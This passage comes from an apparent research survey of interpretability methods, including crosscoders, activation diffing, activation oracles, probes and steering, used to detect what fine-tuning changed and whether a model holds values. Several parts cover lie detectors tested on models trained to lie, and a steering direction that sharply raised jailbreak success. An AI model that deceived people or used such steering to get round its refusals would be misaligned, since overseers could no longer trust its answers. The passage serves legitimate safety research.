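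Larger models have proved harder to decompose. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B and one from Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four texts on which one part of the matrix was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and had it pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, and guessing would give 20%. With their own method, which ties each part to a feature in the activations of the model being studied, the scores were 62% and 57%. They also used their method to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, but only one matrix from each of the larger models.

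By late 2026, researchers could decompose a whole small model or a fragment of a medium-sized one. Decomposing the cheese models might show whether fine-tuning had strengthened the parts that respond to cost or the parts that respond to the names of cheeses. Cao and colleagues suggest comparing tuned and base models this way, along with methods that compare activations, such as crosscoders, but they leave this to future work.

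## What does comparing a model before and after training reveal?

Researchers can also run the base model and the tuned model on the same text and compare their activations at the same layer and token. Subtracting one activation vector from the other gives thousands of numbers, which are no easier to interpret than a difference in weights, so most of the work is translating activations into concepts people recognise.

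### Sparse autoencoders

A model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works because only a few of the concepts matter at any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

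Here *d_i* is the direction of feature *i* (its decoder vector), *f_i(x)* is how active the feature is on this input, and *b* is a constant offset. The activity is never negative, and for most features it is zero on most inputs. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the usual training objective as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right]$$

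The squared term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The other term, an L1 penalty, grows with each feature's activity, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for using fewer features. Multiplying by ‖d_i‖ prevents the network from reducing the penalty without changing the sum, which it could otherwise do by halving every activity and doubling every decoder vector.

This objective does not involve concepts. A person or a language model labels the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each feature is most active and describing what those texts have in common. A feature that responds most strongly to "bargain", "budget" and "cheap flights" might get the label "affordability". That label is an interpretation of some examples, and it can be wrong or too broad.

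### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate autoencoder on each model would give two dictionaries whose entries need not correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a way around this. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. On any input, each feature has one activity level, which the crosscoder computes from the activations of both models, but it has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

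$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{m} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert\right)\right]$$

The index *m* runs over the two models. If a feature helps to rebuild only the tuned model's activations, training should shrink its base decoder vector to almost nothing, so the lengths of the two vectors indicate where the feature belongs. Researchers compare them with a relative decoder norm, which has several versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

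$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

They call a feature base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it scores above 0.9. The three features below are invented.

| Feature | Norm in base model | Norm in tuned model | Score | Class |
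|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price of goods | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.545 | Shared |
| An assistant recommending the cheaper option | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.975 | Tuned-only |
| Insults in forum replies | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Base-only |

Features that fall between these ranges stay unclassified. The score also does not measure direction. Two decoder vectors of equal length can point different ways, which would mean that both models respond to the same inputs but represent them differently.

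Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear clusters: those shared by both models, and between four and five thousand specific to each. Some base-only features represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages, but most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors. In a few thousand cases, though, the alignment was very low or negative, and the team suspected that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

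### How the penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues showed two ways the L1 penalty alone could produce much of the three-cluster pattern, which had looked like a discovery about the models.

One of them, complete shrinkage, is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a feature's activity is fixed at 1 and a model's activations contain the feature with strength *c*. Training sets the crosscoder's decoder length *n* for that model to minimise (c − n)² + λn, which gives n = c − λ/2, or 0 if *c* is smaller than λ/2. Let λ be 0.5, and let the feature's strength be 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the base model. The decoder lengths are then 0.75 for the tuned model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is exactly 1, so the feature looks tuned-only even though the base model has it at a fifth of the tuned model's strength.

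The other, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty adds the two norms. A shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model receives the same penalty as a pair of features, one base-only and one tuned-only, that each have a norm of 1 and are active on the same inputs. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and tuned-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

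To detect both problems, the researchers calculate what multiple of a supposedly tuned-only feature best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the tuned model. If the first multiple divided by the second is near 0, the feature is specific to the tuned model, and if it is near 1, both models have the feature equally. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An L1 crosscoder classified 3,176 features as tuned-only, and most of them failed the check.

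BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity, largely solved the problem. It drops the penalty on norms, keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs (about 100 per token in this experiment) and sets the rest to zero. Most of the tuned-only features it found passed the check. They responded to requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings, among other things. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

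The team also tested whether the features affected the chat model's behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not predict which features mattered. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the whole BatchTopK dictionary failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured.

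A crosscoder also has a limited number of features, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why it tends to use them for what the models share. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is double. Model-specific features have to be active more often to be worth learning, and they end up responding to several unrelated things. In simulations with known features, this happened when the dictionary was not much larger than the number of true features, and real models probably have far more features than any dictionary. To counter this, the team designated some features as shared and gave them a much lower penalty, which left the others freer to represent differences.

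Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and reserve part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero. In simulations, this found more of the features that were exclusive to one model, but it also produced more false positives. They used the method to compare two unrelated chat models, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and found a feature for American exceptionalism that was specific to Llama. The cheese experiment started from an earlier version of the same Llama model, which may already have had a similar feature. Finding a pro-America feature after the cheese training would therefore be weak evidence that the training created it, unless the base model lacked it.

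Better sparsity only partly answers that question. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different circumstances. This is a serious limitation for research on values, because fine-tuning often works by adjusting what a model can already do.

### Reading the average difference

Some training leaves a trace that researchers can read without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes experiments on 33 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known trait so that researchers can test methods on them. Twenty were trained on false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, six to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference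 for cats from training on number sequences. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the training. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right), \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

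They then interpreted this average by finding the tokens it makes more likely and by adding it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. For the cat-loving model, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the average added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about a "cozy cat coffee".

To avoid relying on their own interpretation, the team gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent then described what the training had been for, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2, roughly the grade for naming the right topic, on 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so on 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble with details, with the first scoring 4 or more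 on 30% of the organisms and the chat-only agent on 1%.

A model trained on cake recipes shows signs of that training even while reading the first words of an unrelated web page. The researchers suspected overfitting, because a model whose training examples all concern cakes can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this on three models fine-tuned on false facts. For each, they took the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models, and reset the component along that direction to its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two, as expected if the signs were a side effect of overfitting. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because resetting almost any direction made its predictions worse.

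Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially a small Llama model. The team found little or no trace from broad chat training, which covers many topics and aims.

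High detection rates on narrow model organisms may therefore reflect how artificial the organisms are. A company's assistant trains on far more varied data, and a method that easily identifies a model fine-tuned on cake baking could find nothing in it. Averaging over unrelated text is also a poor way to look for a value, because it picks out whatever fine-tuning made always active. A standard that applies only when the model chooses between two products could largely disappear from the average. A model trained only on cheese transcripts might show a clear trace of cheese whether or not it had learned anything about affordability.

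### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow training causes a different problem for crosscoders. If the change is small, it adds little to the reconstruction error, and the crosscoder spends its features on something else. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term that rewards predicting the difference itself:

$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{i \in \text{non-shared}} f_i\left(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

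They reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features and use only these to explain the difference between the base and tuned models. The training data includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from the base model and half from the tuned one, because the models' activations should differ most on text that only one of them would write.

Kassem and colleagues tried Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms of the same four kinds. For each, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms and checked whether steering with them changed the trained behaviour and whether the texts that activated them most were relevant to that behaviour. At least one feature passed both checks in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts). A grader who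 saw only Delta-Crosscoder's output identified the training about as well as the agents that read average differences, except for the cat-loving model, where the agents did better.

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as an organism for which a method finds nothing, which most people would call a miss. There were false positives in the usual sense, because in most cases only one of the top three features had any systematic effect. The paper also compares a Llama model with an exact copy of itself, and every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding because identical models have no difference to explain. Comparing a model with a copy given some further, unremarkable training would be a harder test.

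The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the researchers steered it by adding the cake feature. The base model could evidently use that direction before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not have created a feature even if it stands out sharply in a comparison.

### Six ways of training on preferences

All of these organisms had narrow training. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied training closer to ordinary practice. They trained three small chat models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on a general preference dataset called UltraFeedback, using DPO and five other methods on each. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning that score responses the model has just written. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, SimPO resembles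 DPO but needs no reference model, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term.

The team measured behaviour with MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that another language model grades out of 10. They also trained probes to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones using the activations at each response's final token. The table gives the average grades and compares the probes' performance with that of probes on the original chat models.

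| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Preference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.33 | 7.35 | 4.84 | – |
| KTO | 6.31 | 7.28 | 4.70 | Better |
| GRPO | 6.36 | 7.35 | 4.69 | Better |
| PPO | 6.23 | 7.37 | 4.94 | About the same |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 7.33 | 4.59 | About the same |
| DPO | 6.45 | 7.39 | 4.70 | Worse on Llama and Qwen |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 5.41 | 4.70 | Worse on Llama and Qwen |

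ORPO badly damaged two of the models, which is plain from their grades alone. The grades for DPO and KTO are within 0.15 of each other on every model, but on Llama and Qwen, KTO made preferred and rejected responses easier to separate and DPO made them harder to separate. Crosscoders showed that both methods kept most features shared, but DPO rotated more of them away from their original directions. The effects also varied between model families, so one cannot assume that a method changes every model in the same way.

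The result is a useful warning against inferring a model's internal changes from its test scores, but the study is small, with each grade based on 80 turns of conversation. All the training used low-rank adapters on the attention weights, and Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test whether the differences affect behaviour. The paper also describes dictionaries of 4,096 features but discusses features numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132, which do not fit a dictionary of that size. A probe that separates preferred from rejected responses could be using length or formatting, so better separation would not show that KTO had taught the models better values.

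### Turning activations into sentences

Features need labels, and lists of tokens need someone to interpret them. A newer group of tools produces the interpretation directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a model to answer questions about activations. They take a vector *v* from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

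$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

An oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the text that produced them has a positive sentiment. Its training set contains about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations. None of the examples come from fine-tuned models. Still, when researchers gave an oracle the difference between a base model's activations and those of a version trained on bad advice, it could usually name the subject of the advice. It did about as well as the method of reading average activation differences, although half of the fine-tuned models' training data was ordinary chat.

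An activation oracle can give a convincing answer without finding anything beyond the input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and infer its answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Given activations from a conversation in which a model recommends cream cheese over Brie, an oracle might answer "affordability" based on general information about the prices of the two cheeses.

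One check is to ask about something the text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave them a prompt containing only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food and sport. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that fine-tuning had added to the models, but most of their answers were wrong. They are also not trained to express uncertainty, so their wording does not show which answers are guesses.

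Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, have a check of sorts in their training. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. Instead, one copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and another copy, the reconstructor *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the error:

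$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Both copies are first trained on summaries of text written by Claude, because the verbalizer otherwise produces nonsense. After that stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually fit the theme but get details wrong, and that claims are more likely to be true when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They also check descriptions against other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker.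 The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", and the team eventually found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

In another check, the researchers edited a description to see how the model's output changed. As Claude composed a couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a coming rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the results. About half the time, the second line then ended as expected from the edit. This shows that the description captured something that influences the output, but not that every statement in it was true.

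Both tools read activations, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to describe changes to its weights. The method, diff interpretation tuning, starts from thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known answer to a question such as "What topic were you trained on?". The researchers then train one adapter that makes any of these versions answer correctly when added to it. Because they created every weight change themselves, they can check whether the descriptions are also correct for changes the adapter wasn't trained on.

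In one experiment, each version of Qwen3-4B was trained to work a particular topic, such as basketball, into its answers only when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. After training on 4,660 of these versions, the adapter described the topics of 100 others with an average score of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the models. But an adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on models trained on news stories, close to the minimum of 1.

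When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it was right for none of the 100 test versions, and the same happened with four other models. This failure matters more for values than the success with topics, because a value and a surface pattern can concern the same topic and differ only in the circumstances that activate them, which the adapter could not report.

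### What an affordability feature would show

Suppose researchers compared the affordability-trained cheese model with its base model and found a tuned-only feature that passed the checks for false differences. If the texts that activated it most were all about low prices, the researchers could reasonably conclude that training had affected how the model represents affordability, which would be worth knowing, especially if they had no access to the training data.

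The feature would not show that the model chooses by price. It might come from the documents about affordability and reflect only that the model discusses the subject more readily. The altered dispatcher model endorsed a charter that it rarely followed, and comparing it with its base model would probably have turned up features for the charter as well.

Comparing the two models' features can also miss a real change. Fine-tuning could have made the model choose by price just by connecting its existing concept of cost more strongly to its recommendations. A crosscoder might then class the cost feature as shared, with nearly equal norms in both models, and the list of tuned-only features would contain nothing about affordability.

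## Is the value represented inside the model?

Researchers can start from the value and look for a direction that tracks it inside a single model, instead of comparing two versions of a model. They usually find one, because language models represent many things, but it is much harder to establish what the direction tracks.

### Two ways to find a direction

The older way is to train a linear probe. Researchers collect responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, label them 1 and 0, and record the model's activation vector *h* for each. They then adjust a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* until the following quantity is as close as possible to the labels:

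$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector *w* is the direction, and σ is the logistic function used in the DPO loss. Its output *p* therefore lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that a response supports the value.

The other way needs no training. Researchers average the activations of the supporting responses *S* and the opposing responses *O*, then subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{r \in S} h(r) - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{r \in O} h(r)$$

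Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are differences of this kind. The procedure for finding them is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A language model turns the description into opposing instructions and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Researchers use these vectors to monitor traits, strengthen or suppress them, and predict how fine-tuning data will shift them.

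A probe and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, one for how cheap a recommended item is and one for how enthusiastic the wording is. Two responses that support affordability have activations (2, 3) and (2, −1), and two that oppose it have (0, 1) and (0, −3). The two groups average (2, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2), which gives cheapness and enthusiasm equal weight. A probe trained for long enough on the same responses puts nearly all its weight on cheapness, because that number alone separates the groups.

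A gushing recommendation of an expensive painting has activations (0, 6). Its dot product with the difference of means is 12, higher than for either response that supported affordability (10 and 2), but the probe correctly classifies it as opposing affordability. The probe does better here only because enthusiasm varied so much within each group. If every supporting response had been enthusiastic and every opposing one unenthusiastic, the probe could have relied on enthusiasm too.

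### How a probe can learn a proxy

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can fail in the same way as the model under study, by learning something that merely goes along with the intended property. It can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

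$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The neural network's accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's.

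*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. One answer is to design the control to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than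 their controls.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a model represents a particular value, because a probe can be selective while detecting the wrong property. Suppose a probe meant to detect affordability detects American origin instead. It has found a real pattern in the activations rather than memorised its labels, so it will fail on random labels and its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, is therefore too generous about values when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question.

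A probe that appears to detect truth can be tracking something else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data. On negated versions of those facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

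More negations would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that a truth probe might be detecting, such as whether a statement is commonly believed or socially acceptable to assert. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they already know to be true or false, and the true ones are usually also widely believed. The problem is worse for values, since people often disagree about which response is fair or honest.

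Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, pairs each question *q* with a "yes" answer, x⁺, and a "no" answer, x⁻. It trains a probe to give the two answers probabilities that add up to 1, as they should if the probe tracks truth, and to avoid sitting on the fence:

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reduce this loss to zero. Let g(q) be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = g(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − g(q). The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.

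Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes picked up whatever was most prominent in a model's activations. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, probes that had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many of them separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. When the prompts mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

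The most promising remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B using questions where truth conflicts with a likely proxy for it. In one set, the user asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. All but one of the existing probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they had evidently learned, at least in part, to detect obedience. The remaining probe scored zero on a different test.

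Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where an instruction forced the model to answer wrongly. It scored 1.0 on the brackets test, as expected of a probe trained to ignore obedience. It also scored 0.976 when the model was told to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which is more impressive because the probe's training data contained no such characters. The team expects that other proxies remain. One sign of this is that an earlier probe on Gemma 4 passed all three proxy tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

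Cooney (2026) developed that earlier probe in *Did you lie?* and also found that four lie detectors worked reasonably well on models instructed to lie. On 13 model organisms trained to lie, the median accuracy of every detector that used activations or token probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still reached 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed. A direction found by telling a model how to behave may therefore miss similar behaviour that comes from training.

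### Values with and without instructions

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction for values in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including benevolence, power, security and achievement, and 26,334 real user queries that bear on them. Several chat models answered the queries twice, once without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and once with one telling them to prioritise a given value. Another model judged which responses expressed the value. For each value, the team computed one difference of means from the unprompted responses and another from the prompted ones.

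The two directions for a value overlapped but were not the same. To see what each contributed, the team removed the overlap by subtracting from one vector its component along the other:

$$v_{\text{unprompted}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{unprompted}} - \frac{v_{\text{unprompted}} \cdot v_{\text{prompted}}}{v_{\text{prompted}} \cdot v_{\text{prompted}}}\, v_{\text{prompted}}$$

They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all four vectors. The table shows how much each one raised the model's scores for the target value, averaged over ten values and five languages. It also shows how varied the steered English responses were, measured roughly as the share of distinct two-word sequences.

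| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) | Variety of wording | Frequent words for achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 | 0.362 | work, project, high |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 | 0.342 | achievement, growth, goals |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 | 0.402 | provide, consider, term |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 | 0.203 | achieve, excellence, goal |

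The prompted direction steers the model somewhat more strongly, especially on the questionnaire, and keeps most of that effect when the overlap is removed. It also makes the model repeat the name of the value. The unprompted direction produces more varied responses that often express achievement without naming it.

The two directions seem to share the meaning of the value. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar ones close together and conflicting ones opposite, and the shared components roughly reproduced this arrangement. The contrasts between prompted and unprompted directions instead pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. This suggests that prompting adds something general, which Han and colleagues argue is compliance. When they added the average contrast to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of attempts to make it answer harmful requests rose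 from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark.

If researchers find a direction for honesty by telling a model to be honest, that direction may partly represent following instructions. A model could then score highly on it while only performing honesty, without holding it as a value. The problem may be especially acute in this study because the team built the prompted directions from responses by models that were all instructed to express a value, so the responses that expressed it were also the ones that complied. Persona vectors, by contrast, compare two groups that both follow instructions, so some of the compliance should cancel out.

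An unprompted direction is better evidence of a held value, but it may partly track the topic, because the responses that expressed achievement and those that didn't were often answers to different questions. Almost any assistant asked for help with a career plan, for example, will probably give an answer about achievement. Frequent words such as "work" and "project" are consistent with the direction partly tracking the topic.

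### GYROval and the problem of early layers

Forcing a model to choose between two options gives a more direct measure of preference. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. The scenarios cover two axes from cross-national survey research: sacred to secular values, and obedience to emancipation. Most of the study concerns how consistently 20 models choose, but the team also examined the activations of four open models on scenarios selected mainly because the models disagreed about them.

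Linear probes predicted a model's choices with 68% to 97% accuracy. Some models nearly always choose the same side, so these figures should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the model's more common choice. The probe for Gemma was 96.7% accurate on the obedience axis, only 6.7 points above that baseline, while the probe for T-lite was 93.3% accurate on the sacred–secular axis, 40 points above it. The team also picked the best layer using the same data it used to measure accuracy, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

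Didenko and colleagues then computed the difference of means between a model's two kinds of choice and wrote it into the residual stream, one layer at a time. The table gives the share of choices that flipped at the most effective layer. Layer 0 is the embedding layer.

| Model | Obedience–emancipation | Layer | Sacred–secular | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.7% | 0 | 50.0% | 2 |
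| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 0 | 100.0% | 0 |
| a-vibe | 88.0% | 0 | 96.0% | 0 |
| T-lite | 90.9% | 13 | 76.0% | 14 |

In three of the four models, the intervention worked best at or near the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before the model combines any words. A direction that separates the two kinds of choice at the embedding layer must reflect which words appear in the text, because no judgement about the whole scenario can exist there yet. Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo give another reason for caution about early layers. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the next one but 5.4 points less selective, possibly because word identity is easier to read there.

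An early peak suggests that the direction reflects wording more than judgement, but a change at layer 0 passes through every later layer, so it could flip a choice by altering a judgement the model makes later. The flip rates in these three models were also about equally high at every depth, so layer 0 is hardly a peak. In T-lite, the effect is strongest in the middle layers, which is better evidence that the direction involves some processing of the scenario.

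The order of the options raises a more serious doubt. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where the team could identify the emancipative or secular option, it came second, and the order never changed during the main experiment. A direction that represented "choose the second option" would have separated the models' choices nearly as well as a direction for secular values, and writing it into the model would have flipped those choices. Swapping the options would distinguish the two directions, and Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun part of the benchmark with both orders.

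A comparison of directions from two models adds to the doubt. On the sacred–secular axis, T-lite's direction was almost at right angles to Qwen3's (cosine similarity 0.006). Yet writing T-lite's direction into Qwen3 flipped all nine choices on which the two models disagreed. Flipping Qwen3's choices evidently doesn't require Qwen3's own direction for secular values.

Didenko and colleagues note that the intervention shows the direction can influence a choice when someone manipulates it, but not that it governs the model's choices otherwise. They also left their 40 control scenarios out of this analysis, so they don't know whether the direction is specific to the values they meant to study.

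### A signal of expected success

A preference might also show up in a more general signal that tracks the model's estimate of how well it will do. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. Their title uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of expected future reward, so "expected-success signal" is a clearer name here.

They found the signal using 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player knows the rule, the one important difference between the text before the dash and the text after it is that success is assured after the dash. The difference between the mean activations for these two parts gave a direction that also tracked confidence in unrelated tasks. On mathematics problems, the signal dropped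 just before Qwen3 abandoned a line of reasoning, and artificially raising it made Qwen3 reconsider less often.

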